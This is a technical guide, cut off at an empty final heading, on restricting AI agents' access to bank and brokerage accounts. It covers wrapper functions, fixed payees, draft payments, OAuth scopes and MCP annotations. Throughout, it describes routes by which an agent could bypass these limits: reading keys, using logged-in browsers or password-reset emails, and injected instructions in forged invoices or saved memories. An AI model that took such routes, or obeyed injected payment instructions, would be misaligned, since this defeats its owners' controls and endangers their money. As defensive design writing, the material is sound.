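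British account details can be used in a similar way. Jeremy Clarkson, a television presenter, printed his account number and sort code in The Sun to show that people could only use them to pay money in. In January 2008 he admitted that somebody had used them to set up a £500 direct debit to a charity.

These numbers are hardly secret, since every paper check shows them and customers need them to pay the firm by transfer. But the agent doesn't need the full numbers, because the last four digits are enough to tell the operating account from the savings account, and it cannot reveal digits it never receives. Withholding the rest, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, therefore protects money as well as privacy.

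A firm that builds its own wrapper has to remove account numbers itself. Even with a read-only key, Mercury's ordinary call for reading an account returns the full account and routing numbers along with the balance, so the wrapper has to drop both fields before the response reaches the model. The EU's PSD2 restricts access to "sensitive payment data", but for account information and payment initiation services, that term excludes the account holder's name and account number.

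### Operations that blur the label

Many products that cannot change the account can still change other records. FinContext classifies six of its ten tools as reading data and four as writing data without affecting the bank account. Other companies separate reading from writing differently, so it helps to check whose records each operation changes.

| Operation | The account | The records of the bank or data service | The agent's own records |
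|---|---|---|---|
| Sync transactions | No change | The stored copy is updated | May receive the new data |
| Save a memory | No change | No change | Changed |
| Relabel a transaction | No money moves | Changed, if the label is stored there | Changed, if the label is stored there |
| Run a free-form query | No change | No change, if the database login can only read | No change |
| Link another account for viewing | No change | A new consent and a new credential | The agent can read more |

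Syncing is the mildest case, but companies classify it in different ways. ChatGPT syncs automatically as part of a product that cannot change accounts. FinContext counts its sync tool as a write. PocketSmith, a budgeting service, has two connectors for Claude, one read-only and one with full access. Anthropic's *PocketSmith Complete Access* lists syncing bank feeds under the full-access connector, along with categorizing transactions and creating rules. A user who picks the read-only connector may therefore have to update the data some other way.

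A saved memory changes only the agent's own records, but it can affect every later answer. ChatGPT can save details such as a savings goal or a debt to a relative and use them in future conversations about money. If an attacker got a false detail saved, such as a new account number for a supplier, it could reappear in an answer weeks after the malicious text had disappeared. ChatGPT users can view and delete these memories. Era reports that Anthropic designed Claude to keep nothing in memory from a chat that drew on linked accounts, and Anthropic says Claude is also designed not to search such chats later. This prevents one kind of lasting error, but users have to explain their circumstances again.

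A request to relabel a transaction can have different effects depending on the tool. FinContext changes the label in its own database and leaves the bank's version unchanged. Mercury's API can change the data attached to the transaction at the bank, where the firm's accountant may rely on it. Neither change moves money, but either could lead to a payment if a person or program pays according to labels. For the firm, an agent that can relabel transactions at the bank should not count as read-only.

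A free query language is harder to judge from its description. FinContext's `stat` tool accepts queries in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the company describes the tool as read-only. SQL can also change or delete data, so the database has to refuse those commands. If a wrapper opens a read-only session but passes along whatever the model wrote and accepts several commands at once, the first command can end that session and the next can delete records. A database login with permission only to read is much safer. Even then, a free query can return every column that login can read, including an account number somebody forgot to exclude, whereas `list_transactions` returns only the fields its developer chose.

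Linking an outside account can set it up for viewing or for transfers. U.S. Bank tells customers that linking accounts from other institutions gives them view-only access to balances and transactions. Elsewhere, linking prepares the outside account to receive transfers, so it is a preparatory change and not part of read-only access. Linking for viewing moves no money but increases what the agent can disclose. FinContext's tool returns a web address where a person has to log in to the bank, so the agent cannot link an account alone. The agent can still ask the person to log in, and an injected instruction could make that request sound routine.

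A tool can also affect the user's money without touching any linked account. Anthropic's *Era Context*, a directory entry for Era's connector, lists tools for checking balances and analysing spending, along with one called `billing__upgrade`. Judging by its name, this tool moves the user to a more expensive Era plan. If an agent called it by mistake, the user's next bill from Era could be higher.

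## Leaving functions out of the wrapper and narrowing the rest

Reading the account is enough for the firm's first job but not for its second. To pay approved invoices, the agent needs a wrapper through which some money can move, and the developer has to decide how much each function leaves to the model. The quickest wrapper to write leaves it nearly everything:

```python
def send_money(from_account, to_account, amount):
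    return bank.transfer(from_account, to_account, amount)

def call_api(method, path, body):
    return bank.request(method, path, body)
```

The model fills in every value in parentheses. With `send_money`, the agent can send any amount from either account to any account number it has read. `call_api` is a pass-through function, so the model can write any request and the wrapper forwards it with the firm's key attached. The agent can do anything the key allows, including adding a payee or creating another key.

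### Removing the pass-through

The developer should delete `call_api` first. While it exists, the agent can use it to do anything the other functions block, so improving `send_money` would be pointless.

Established companies also offer pass-throughs, which can give an agent a whole API through a short list of tools. Square, an American payments company, has an MCP server that connects AI tools "directly to the full Square API platform". Anthropic's *Square*, the server's entry in Claude's directory of connectors, lists only three tools. Judging by their names, two look up information about the API and the third, `make_api_request`, sends requests to it. According to Glama's catalogue entry, *Square Model Context Protocol Server*, the agent gives this third tool a service, a method and the contents of the request. The 38 available services include payments, refunds, payouts and bank accounts.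 The tool's definition rejects any other input but allows anything inside the request.

Square probably chose this design because separate tools for every operation in 38 services could run into the hundreds, and the model would have to read a description of each. Customers who run the server on their own computer can still narrow its access by turning off all writes with the `DISALLOW_WRITES` setting, and those who use the hosted version can grant only some scopes when they log in.

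The firm needs only a handful of operations, so it has no such excuse. Writing one function for each is easier than keeping `call_api` and trying to foresee every dangerous request a filter should block. A filter that blocks every path containing "transfer" would let payments through at Mercury, where the path for sending money ends in `transactions`. A filter that allows only GET requests would stop the payments, but the agent could still fetch the full account and routing numbers that Mercury returns with a balance.

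For the payment job, the developer writes only functions for listing transactions, listing payees and paying. The agent has no way to add a payee, draw on a credit line or create a key through this wrapper, whatever an attacker instructs it to do. It can still send the firm's money to anyone, because the developer hasn't narrowed `send_money`.

### Fixing the source and the destination

The next change takes the choice of account away from the model:

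```python
OPERATING = "operating-account-id"

def send_money(to_account, amount):
    return bank.transfer(OPERATING, to_account, amount)
```

The agent can no longer pay from savings, because the function has no input for choosing a different source account. If a model adds a `from_account` value anyway, the wrapper should reject the call. If the wrapper ignored the value, it would take money from the operating account for a payment the model had specified from savings. This change protects the $120,000 in savings, but the agent can still send the other $40,000 to a stranger.

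To prevent that, the developer replaces the free-text destination with a closed list:

```python
PAYEES = {
    "cleaning": "payee-id-1",
    "software": "payee-id-2",
    "landlord": "payee-id-3",
}

def send_money(payee, amount):
    return bank.transfer(OPERATING, PAYEES[payee], amount)
```

The model now chooses a short name, and the wrapper looks up the payee's record at the bank. If a forged invoice contains a new account number, the agent has no input to put it in. The tool's schema can also list the permitted names, which helps the model choose a valid one. But the model can still write a name that isn't on the list, so the wrapper's lookup has to fail for any such name.

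An older example of a closed list comes from a package that connects Robinhood, an American brokerage, to the programming language R. According to R Documentation's *Place an ACH transfer to and from your RobinHood account*, the transfer function takes an amount and the address of a bank account that the customer has already linked. An agent with this function could not send money to a stranger's account unless it could also link one. But the function makes both deposits and withdrawals, depending on whether the caller writes "deposit" or "withdraw". A developer who wanted to allow only withdrawals would also have to hard-code that value.

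Even with a fixed list of payees, the agent can still pay the wrong supplier, pay too much or pay twice. The supplier and amount are already on the invoice, so the developer can remove both inputs and have the agent pass only an invoice number. The wrapper then takes the supplier and amount from the approved record. If the agent misreads $4,200 as $42,000, the wrapper still pays $4,200. This works only if the agent cannot edit the approved records.

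### Preparing a payment and releasing it

The last change divides a payment into two operations. One prepares the payment, and the other releases it to the bank for execution. The agent gets only the first:

```python
def prepare_payment(invoice_number):
    # take() removes the invoice, so each one works only once
    invoice = approved_invoices.take(invoice_number)
    return bank.create_draft(
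        source=OPERATING,
        payee=PAYEES[invoice.supplier],
        amount=invoice.amount,
        reference=invoice_number,
    )
```

The wrapper has no function for releasing a draft. The manager does that in the bank's app, with a login the agent doesn't have. The agent can no longer move money by itself, but it can still prepare a wrong draft that a busy manager may release. The agent also no longer needs to list payees, one of the operations in the original inventory, because the wrapper finds the supplier.

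The split adds less protection here than it would in a wrapper where the agent chooses the payee and the amount, because the manager has already approved each invoice and the draft repeats what she approved. Releasing the draft gives her a second chance to notice a mistake in the records, but she has to handle every invoice twice. A firm with hundreds of small invoices might reasonably let the agent release payments to fixed payees instead.

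Preparing a payment and releasing it have to be separate at the bank too. A key that can prepare payments but not release them may still allow other changes, as Revolut's scope for drafts does.

### Robinhood's ten tools

Robinhood opened its brokerage to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. In the launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) describes a dedicated account for the agent, separate from the rest of the customer's portfolio. The agent can spend only what the customer deposits there, which makes it a prefunded account. The agent connects through an MCP server that Robinhood runs. In June 2026, Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* listed ten tools:

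| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| `get_accounts` | See all the customer's Robinhood accounts |
| `get_portfolio` | See the portfolio's value and the money available for purchases |
| `get_equity_positions` | See the shares held and what they cost |
| `get_equity_quotes` | Get current prices for up to 20 stocks |
| `get_equity_orders` | See the status and history of orders |
| `get_equity_tradability` | Check whether a stock can be traded, including in fractions of a share |
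| `search` | Find a company's ticker symbol |
| `review_equity_order` | Simulate an order and get warnings about it |
| `place_equity_order` | Place an order |
| `cancel_equity_order` | Cancel an open order |

None of the ten withdraws money, transfers it or links a bank account. Only `place_equity_order` can spend any, and at the time it accepted only long stock orders, so the agent could buy shares and sell the ones it had bought but could not sell borrowed shares to bet on a falling price. Robinhood introduces the list with "including", so there may have been others. A customer can check by using any MCP application to request the server's current list.

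Robinhood gives the agent both `review_equity_order` and `place_equity_order`, so the same agent can prepare an order and release it. The review can help an agent notice that an order is unusually large or badly timed, but it doesn't prevent the agent from placing the order. Robinhood says customers can look at an order before the agent places it, but warns that an agent told to act without approval can trade without their confirmation.

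Robinhood's agentic trading product restricts trading much more tightly than reading. According to the *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can trade only in its own account but can read all the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions, transactions and watchlists. Someone who deposits $500 to try out an agent therefore also lets it see any retirement account they have at Robinhood. Some tasks do require seeing the whole portfolio, such as checking whether it depends too heavily on one industry, which is one of Robinhood's examples. But that check doesn't require account numbers. In the launch announcement, Robinhood also warns that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and falls under the provider's terms.

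Robinhood launched a credit card for agents on the same day, and restricted it in a different way. Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* explains that the agent gets access to one virtual card and cannot see anything else in the customer's Robinhood account. It can read the card's number, settings and spending history. Robinhood's server has no function for making purchases, so the agent goes to a shop's website and enters the card number at checkout. The agent can therefore spend only from that card, but at any shop that accepts it. Customers must either approve each purchase in Robinhood's app or set a monthly limit.

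For both products, Robinhood says that customers are "ultimately responsible" for their agents' trades and assume all the risk, and that Robinhood is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions. In May, this at least matched how the product worked, because customers chose agents from other companies, and Robinhood said it neither supervised nor audited those agents.

The argument became weaker in September, when Robinhood began to offer all of its roughly 29 million customers agents that it hosts itself, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These agents also trade from a dedicated account. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports the company's view that hosting an agent is not financial advice, and that acting on its suggestions is like asking the internet or a friend. But unlike these agents, a friend doesn't usually place the order.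 Roberts says it is unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. Until a court or regulator decides, customers should assume that they will bear any loss, and limit their deposits accordingly.

### Two wrappers without a transfer function

A wrapper may lack a transfer function because nothing behind it can make a transfer, or because its developer chose not to expose that ability. The agent sees the same list of tools in both cases.

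FinContext says in *Is it safe to connect my bank account to AI?* that its server has no endpoint, function or tool that starts a transfer. The company also says that it asks Plaid only for transactions and, for some users, investments, and never for a product that moves money. If so, an attacker who took over the server would find no transfer code and would hold access tokens that Plaid won't accept for transfers.

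This is a vendor's description of its own product, and customers can verify only some of it. They can list the ten tools, and when they link a bank, Plaid shows them which kinds of data they are sharing, but they can't see the server's code. FinContext argues that no employee or future owner could use transfer code without writing it first. That is true, but a programmer could write it in an afternoon. The limited access from Plaid is the more reassuring part of the claim, because new code alone would not change it.

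Arturo's *robinhood-mcp* is a free, unofficial server that lets an AI application research a customer's Robinhood portfolio. All 13 of its tools are for reading, and according to its documentation, it cannot execute trades and is "read-only by design". But to log in, it needs the customer's Robinhood username and password, and for some customers also the secret that generates their two-factor codes. It then stores a session token in a file on the customer's computer.

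The server is built on Robin Stocks, a programming library whose function index includes `withdrawl_funds_to_bank_account` (the misspelling is in the original), `unlink_bank_account` and dozens of functions for buying and selling stocks, options and crypto. Arturo's 13 tools use none of these, so an agent that can only call those tools cannot trade. But anyone who got a few lines of code into an update of the package could trade, and so could any program on the computer that read the stored token. The documentation also suggests running a daily portfolio review in Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on the computer, with its permission prompts turned off. An agent set up that way might be able to reach the account without the 13 tools.

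The firm's own wrapper has the same weakness if its key can send wires, because a bug or careless change in the code could undo all the restrictions described so far.

### The most the firm can lose

Four designs for the payment job show how much each kind of narrowing is worth. The calculation takes the worst case, in which the agent sends away every dollar it can and the firm gets none of it back. It assumes that:

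- the operating account holds $40,000 and savings $120,000, and no money comes in during the incident;
- neither account has an overdraft, and the agent cannot borrow, which also rules out spending on the company's credit card;
- nothing refills an account automatically;
- the agent has no way around the wrapper and cannot change a payee's bank details.

| Design | Most the agent can send away | Who can receive it |
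|---|---|---|
| Full access to both accounts | $160,000 | Anyone |
| Payments from the operating account only | $40,000 | Anyone |
| Payments from a separate account holding $2,000 | $2,000 | Anyone |
| Payments from the operating account to fixed payees | $40,000 | The firm's suppliers |

The first figure, $160,000, is the least reliable because it assumes that an agent with full access cannot borrow. Such an agent might be able to apply for a loan or use a credit line, so the assumption is weakest in the design where it matters most. The firm should treat the figure as a minimum for that design.

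Fixed payees limit who can receive the firm's money but not how much an agent can send, so it could still send the cleaning company all $40,000. A thief gets nothing unless he is one of the suppliers, and an honest supplier will normally return an overpayment. The firm may still have trouble paying its rent while it waits, and it could lose the money if the supplier goes bankrupt first. If the firm combines fixed payees with the prefunded account, at most $2,000 can be sent wrongly, and only to suppliers.

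A prefunded account keeps its limit only if the agent cannot refill it. If the firm moved the $2,000 out of its operating account and told the bank to top up the new account from there whenever it ran low, the agent could keep spending until both accounts were empty, and the maximum loss would be back at $40,000. An agent that can make deposits could refill the account itself. Robin Stocks' *Robinhood Functions* lists a function that moves a chosen amount from a linked bank account to Robinhood, so anyone with that function could add money to the account and then lose it.

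Losses can add up with manual refills too, but more slowly. If the bookkeeper adds $2,000 every month without checking where the last $2,000 went, the firm could lose $24,000 in a year. Monthly reconciliation should catch the problem after the first $2,000.

For a trading agent, the limit also depends on what it may trade. A share can't fall below zero, so an agent that only buys shares with its own cash can lose at most $2,000. Losses from short selling have no limit. If the agent borrows 200 shares and sells them at $10, it takes in $2,000. If the price then rises to $30, buying them back takes $6,000, and the agent loses $4,000, twice the original deposit. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a wrapper that prevents short selling by reducing any sell order that exceeds the customer's holdings to the number of shares they hold, and rejecting it if they hold none.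 Robinhood warns that some options strategies can also lose more than the customer invested, and The Information reports that the company soon added options to its agents' tools.

### Unfinished tasks and users who want more

The agent cannot pay the firm's $4,200 cleaning bill from the $2,000 account. The manager could deposit the exact total of the approved invoices, say $13,200 for the cleaning bill and a $9,000 invoice. The agent could then pay both, but the firm could lose $13,200 instead of $2,000. A prefunded account therefore suits many small payments better than a few large ones.

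Fixed payees cause a different kind of delay, because the agent can't pay a new supplier until the bookkeeper adds it to the list. The developer can make this less annoying with a function that asks the bookkeeper to add the supplier. The function should pass on the supplier's name and the invoice number but no account number, so that she gets the bank details from the supplier herself instead of copying them from an invoice that may be forged.

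People may also respond to a narrow wrapper by looking for a broader one. For example, in *Robinhood CLI*, independent developer zaydiscold (2026) offers agents an unofficial connection to a customer's entire Robinhood account, including withdrawals, and calls it much better than the official product. The tool only simulates orders and transfers until the customer turns on two settings. A customer who switches to a tool like this faces a greater risk of loss than they would have with a somewhat less restrictive official product.

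It is hard to tell how many people do this. In June, the project had five stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where programmers use stars as bookmarks, so it had hardly caught on. By late September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for their agents, according to company figures in Roberts's article. That is only about half a percent of its customers, but it shows that many people will accept an agent that cannot withdraw money. Some of them might otherwise have given an agent their password. Robinhood advertised the launch as a way to connect agents "without the workarounds or unofficial APIs" that people use elsewhere.

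The firm has a smaller version of this problem. If the agent keeps failing at some routine task, somebody will eventually give it the bookkeeper's login. The wrapper can help by logging each request it refuses, and the developer can review the log once a month. If the agent often fails to match refunds from suppliers, for instance, he can add a function that lists incoming payments from known suppliers, with the amount and date but not the reference text. The agent can then match the refunds but still cannot send money.

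## Where the restriction is enforced and which other routes it must close

How well a restriction works depends on where the firm puts it and whether the agent can reach the account another way. If the agent had the bookkeeper's login, for example, it could send payments on the bank's website without calling any of the wrapper's functions.

Suppose the firm wants to stop its reconciliation agent from sending money. It could remove that ability in any of five places:

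| Where the firm removes transfers | Who enforces it | What defeats it | Evidence that it is in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Nobody, though the model usually follows it | A misreading or an injected instruction | The text of the prompt, and past runs in which the model obeyed |
| A tool switched off in the application | The company that makes the application | Someone who switches it back on, or another application with the same access | The settings page |
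| A function missing from the wrapper | The developer, through the wrapper's code | A pass-through function, a careless update, or use of the key outside the wrapper | The code, and an error when someone calls the missing function |
| A scope missing from the credential | The bank | A second credential with a wider scope, or the ability to create one | The bank's record of the key, and a refusal when someone uses it to request a transfer directly |
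| A power the account itself lacks | The bank, whichever credential someone uses | Someone who changes the account's settings | The bank's written confirmation, and a refusal even under the owner's login |

An account's type or settings may limit what it can do. For example, some savings accounts can send money only to the same customer's checking account. Many banks also let a business require two people for every outgoing payment, so no single login can make one.

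Gumloop, a platform for building agents, illustrates the second row. According to Gumloop, a customer logs in to Robinhood to connect it, and can then enable or disable individual tools for an agent, including the one that places orders. But Gumloop mentions only one kind of login, for a connection that can trade, so the token behind it can presumably still place orders when that tool is disabled. If a colleague enabled the tool again, the agent could trade without anyone asking Robinhood for new access.

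Hiding a function in the wrapper is weaker than removing it. A model may still try to call a hidden tool by name, so the server must also refuse the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires servers to implement access controls. The July 2026 revision also removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server must check authorization on every request rather than check once at the start and rely on the protocol to remember the result.

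### Why the credential matters more than the tool list

The bank's own limits are the hardest to get around, for reasons that can be set out step by step:

1. The bank decides whether to carry out a request by looking at the credential and the request. It never sees the agent's tool list.
2. The tool list therefore limits only the requests that go through the wrapper.
3. If the agent can read the credential, or get another program to use it, the agent can send requests that bypass the wrapper.
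4. In that case, the agent can do whatever the credential's scope allows, however short its tool list is.

Some providers check where a request comes from as well as its key, as Revolut does for sensitive card details. If the bank accepts a key only from the wrapper's server, a copy of the key is useless on another computer. But an agent that can run programs on the wrapper's server could still use the key.

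The firm can do most about the third step. The wrapper keeps the key out of the model's text, but this isn't enough if the agent can also run commands on the same computer. Many Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers run on the user's own machine and read their key from a settings file, which an agent running under the same user account may be able to open. MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns that other processes on the machine may be able to reach a local server.

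The firm should therefore run the wrapper on a separate server, or at least under a separate user account whose files the agent cannot read. The agent's application then logs in to the wrapper with a credential that the bank doesn't accept. The same Model Context Protocol guidance forbids servers from accepting tokens that weren't issued specifically for them. One reason is that a client with a token for the service behind the server could call that service directly, bypassing the server's limits and monitoring.

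Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) recommends a similar separation, in which a component outside the model obtains a short-lived token, uses it for a particular call and discards it. Auth0 sells a product that does part of this, but it concedes that many real systems fall short because developers pass keys into tool wrappers or expose them in tool settings. Short-lived tokens help against theft, since a token that expires in minutes is useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But expiry doesn't restrict what the agent can do while a token is valid, and it doesn't restrict the agent at all if the agent can request new tokens at any time.

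A research system called Omega separates enforcement from the agent more strictly. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing frameworks let developers limit which tools are available but not set finer policies for agents' actions. Omega enforces such policies in a program outside the agent, and the processor's hardware prevents the agent from reading or changing that program's memory. It also protects against a hostile cloud operator, but that is a much smaller concern for a firm with one bookkeeper, where a separate server is enough.

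The firm needs both a key with narrow permissions and a wrapper that the agent cannot read. The narrow permissions limit the damage if the agent gets the key. But banks don't always offer a key narrow enough for the job, as Revolut's scope for drafts shows. In that case, only the wrapper can block the operations the job doesn't need.

### Scopes from the provider

OAuth is a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without handing over their password. The program sends the account holder to the provider's login page with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes. After she logs in and approves them, the provider issues an access token, which the program attaches to its requests. The provider's API checks each request against the token's scopes and refuses any request they don't cover. Many providers also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange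 for a new access token when the old one expires.

Scopes are often broad. In a hypothetical case from Auth0, a company gives a customer support agent the scope `billing:write` because no narrower billing scope exists. The agent's job is to issue small goodwill refunds, but when a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the scope allows it and the agent pays.

An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests allows much more specific permissions. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, designed it for requests that a scope cannot express well, such as permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant. The program sends a list of objects in a parameter called `authorization_details`. Each object has a type, which determines what else it can contain. A request for the firm could look like this, with the type names from the standard's examples:

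```json
[
  {
    "type": "account_information",
    "actions": ["read_balances", "read_transactions"]
  },
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "4200.00" },
    "creditorName": "Cleaning company",
    "creditorAccount": { "id": "payee-id-1" }
  }
]
```

For reconciliation, the developer would send only the `account_information` object, so the resulting token could not start a payment. For the payment job, he would add the `payment_initiation` object, which specifies the payee and the amount. The bank could then refuse a payment of $42,000 if the manager had approved $4,200. The drawback is that the manager would have to approve each payment on the bank's page as well.

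This works only if the provider enforces the details. The standard requires the provider's authorization server, which handles approvals and issues tokens, to reject unknown types and fields. If the server ignored them, a developer who misspelled the amount field could receive a token with no limit on the amount. The authorization server must also pass the approved details to the API that carries out the request, so that the API can enforce them.

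A developer can also request too much by accident, because an object that lists several actions and several kinds of data covers every combination of them. In one of the standard's examples, a program that requests read and write access to contacts and photos in one object can write to both. If it should only read the contacts, it needs a separate object for each kind of data. If a bank treated accounts the same way, an object that listed both of the firm's accounts and allowed reading and paying would permit payments from savings.

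A program can ask for a token with fewer permissions than the account holder approved. But her original approval stays in force, so a program that still has the refresh token could later request the remaining permissions. The firm should therefore approve its reconciliation agent and its paying agent separately, instead of giving one broad approval and narrowing the tokens afterwards.

The provider returns the details it granted along with the token, so the developer can compare them with the request, although the provider may omit some values. It is harder to find out in advance what a bank supports. Providers can publish the names of the authorization details types they support, but according to *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), the standard defines no metadata to describe those types. Zehavi proposes a way for programs to look up this information, but the proposal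 is only a draft, so for now developers have to read each bank's documentation.

Stripe already uses `authorization_details` for agents that read financial data through Link. According to Stripe, a developer can request four read-only actions, one for each kind of data. Permission to make purchases is a separate OAuth scope, `payment_methods.agentic`, which developers should omit if their agent only reads data. Someone who checked only the `authorization_details` would not learn whether the agent can also pay. Lodderstedt and colleagues permit combining the two methods but recommend that each API use only one.

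Stripe also advises developers to request all four actions at the start, so that customers don't have to authorize the agent again later. This conflicts with least privilege, and the developer of an agent that only needs transactions can ignore this advice. Customers choose which accounts to share. They can also opt in to sharing any account they add to Link in future, which could give an agent access to accounts nobody considered when approving it. Developers can check an agent's access by listing the connected accounts, because each entry includes the actions the customer granted. They have to do this with real accounts, as Stripe has no test environment for the feature.

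### Restricted keys

Many providers also issue API keys, which customers create on the provider's website. An unrestricted key can often do everything the API offers. For a restricted key, the customer selects the permissions. Stripe, for example, lets businesses choose no access, read access or write access for each kind of record.

These permissions usually distinguish between kinds of operation, but not between amounts or payees, so a key that can send a $40 payment can normally send a $40,000 one too. A restricted key therefore works very well for reconciliation but poorly for paying invoices, where the firm still relies on the wrapper to set the payee and the amount.

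Crypto exchanges typically let customers set separate permissions for reading, trading and withdrawals on each API key. If a customer leaves withdrawals disabled, the exchange refuses any withdrawal request made with that key, whichever program sends it. Some exchanges have a separate permission for transfers, which the customer should also check. An agent that only reports on a portfolio doesn't need the trading permission either, and thieves have used trading keys to empty accounts without withdrawing anything.

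The customer can usually change a key's permissions on the exchange's website. If the agent can use a browser that is logged in there, it may be able to enable withdrawals itself. On a bank's website, the bookkeeper may likewise be able to create a new key with full access.

### The read-only label in MCP

An MCP server can use the `readOnlyHint` annotation to indicate whether a tool changes its environment, but the annotation doesn't restrict what the tool can do. A tool that sends money will still work if a developer marks it as read-only.

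As of November 2026, the Model Context Protocol specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The next revision is due on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how this rule came about. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how an application could use such labels if it couldn't trust them. The maintainers decided to call every annotation a hint and let applications decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for MCP's C# development kit, is stricter and tells developers never to rely on annotations from an untrusted server when deciding whether to use a tool.

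A false label can be worse than none, because an application may skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked as read-only, leaving the user no chance to stop the call. Applications are supposed to assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes, but according to the March post, they vary in how strictly they do this.

Labels can also become wrong by accident, for example when a developer adds a feature to a tool and forgets to update its annotation. The firm should still label its own tools correctly, because this can spare the bookkeeper unnecessary prompts. But Model Context Protocol advises developers who need a guarantee to use controls outside the annotations, such as the authorization layer or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A bank key that cannot authorize payments is one such control.

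### Other ways into the account

An agent with a read-only wrapper and a read-only key may still be able to move money through other tools. People routinely combine tools from several MCP servers, so the risk depends on the whole set. Model Context Protocol reports that researchers have demonstrated this kind of risk with a calendar connector and a separate tool that runs code. A firm therefore has to review every tool the agent can use, including those unrelated to finance.

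If the agent controls the bookkeeper's browser, she may already be logged in to the bank there. The bank cannot easily tell the agent's clicks from hers, so the agent can do almost anything she can do on the website. The firm should give the agent a separate browser profile with no saved logins, preferably on a computer she doesn't use for banking, and block the bank's website there. Asking her to log out each time is less reliable because she will sometimes forget. Many banks also require a code from her phone for a payment, but they may not require one to change a label or download a statement.

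**A command line.** An agent that can run commands can use any program and read any file that its user account can. It might find the bank key in an old script and send its own request to the bank. The simplest solution is to leave this tool out, since neither reconciliation nor paying invoices needs it. If the firm wants it for other work, the agent should run in a sandbox that doesn't contain the wrapper's files and can connect only to approved addresses, which shouldn't include the bank's.

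People keep passwords in browsers, spreadsheets and chat messages, and an agent searching the firm's documents may find them. The firm should move them to a password manager that the agent cannot open. If anyone has pasted a bank key into a shared document, the bookkeeper should cancel the key and create a new one, because copies may remain in backups or search indexes even after the original is deleted. A second login factor on her phone also helps, unless somebody has stored the secret that generates its codes on the same computer, as some users of *robinhood-mcp* have to do.

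An email inbox may give the reconciliation agent another route into the bank account. This route is easy to miss because the agent needs to read suppliers' invoices, and the bank may send password reset links to the same address. Read-only access is enough to see such a link, and an agent that can also open web pages might be able to use it. The firm can have suppliers send invoices to a separate address and give the agent access only to that inbox. It should register the bank login to a mailbox the agent cannot read, and should not automatically forward the bank's messages to the invoice address.

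A firm might connect its assistant to the bank through a read-only server and to its accounting software through a connector that can pay bills. The agent can then make payments even though its connection to the bank is read-only. An administrator should remove connectors the job doesn't need and prevent other employees from adding new ones to this agent. The administrator should also disconnect the removed connectors at the provider, because removing a connector from the application may leave its token valid.

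If the reconciliation agent can send messages to the paying agent, it may be able to ask for a payment. Separate credentials don't prevent this, because the paying agent would use its own. The firm can stop the two from communicating, or have the paying agent accept only invoice numbers from the approved records, which the reconciliation agent cannot edit. If an agent can start others to help with a task, the new agents should get no more tools or credentials than it has.

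A general assistant on the bookkeeper's laptop is useful largely because it can read her email and use her browser and all her other applications. If the firm removed that access to close the last two routes, she would probably stop using the assistant. It is easier to run the finance agent separately, with its own user account and a few tools, and keep the general assistant away from the bank.

Even then, the general assistant may be able to reach her logins. If the firm cannot completely separate the assistant from them, it can ask the bank to require the manager to approve every outgoing payment on a device the assistant cannot use.

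## How restriction differs from permission checks at runtime

Capability restriction limits which operations an agent can attempt, while a runtime permission check evaluates an operation after the agent attempts it. Iyer and Babu make the same distinction between their method and guardrails, which evaluate actions an agent has already attempted.

| | Capability restriction | Runtime permission check |
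|---|---|---|
| When the decision happens | Before the agent starts, when people write the wrapper and create the key | At each call |
| What it depends on | The operation and any values the developer fixed | The call's inputs, earlier calls and the current state of accounts and records |
| What an attacker can influence | Nothing, unless he can change the code or the key | The inputs, and any record he can alter that the check relies on |
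| How it fails | The developer leaves an operation in by mistake, or the agent has another route to the account | A rule is missing or wrong, a record is false, or a person approves without looking |
| What a reviewer must inspect | The functions, the key's scope and the other routes | The rules, the code that applies them, the records they use and who can change those records |

When an agent is restricted to the functions a developer has written, forgetting a payment function means that a cleaning bill, for example, goes unpaid and somebody complains. With runtime permission checks, a forgotten check lets through every payment that check would have blocked, and the firm may not notice until money is missing.

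Runtime checks are worth this risk when the same operation is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with a `send_money` tool. The assistant needs the tool when its user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but a transfer would be theft if the user had only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow both transfers or block both.

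### Whether omission is itself a check

One could object that leaving out a function is also a runtime check, because while the agent is running, the server compares each requested tool name with a list and refuses any it doesn't recognize.

If the server has no `send_wire` function, it refuses every call to it, regardless of the call's inputs, earlier calls or anything the agent has read. An attacker who makes the agent request `send_wire` a thousand times, with any amount and any justification, gets the same error each time. Even if a bug stopped the server from refusing, there would be no wire function to run. Similarly, the bank checks an API key's scope at every request, but whoever created the key has already decided which requests it allows.

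The distinction between a restriction and a runtime check is less clear for a function with a closed list of payees, because the wrapper does look at an input. However, the developer could replace that function with three others, `pay_cleaning`, `pay_software` and `pay_landlord`, and the agent could do exactly the same things as before, so the closed list is still a restriction. A $500 cap could likewise be replaced with 50,000 functions per supplier, one for each amount from one cent to $500. Nobody would write that many, so in practice the cap is a runtime check, and the comparison can contain bugs. For example, it might ignore the currency and allow a payment of 500 units of a more valuable one.

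A fixed list of functions cannot express a weekly spending limit, because a $400 payment may be within the limit on Monday and over it on Friday, depending on what the agent has already spent. Software could recompute the list of tools at each step, but the list would then depend on the agent's history.

### Five rules for paying invoices

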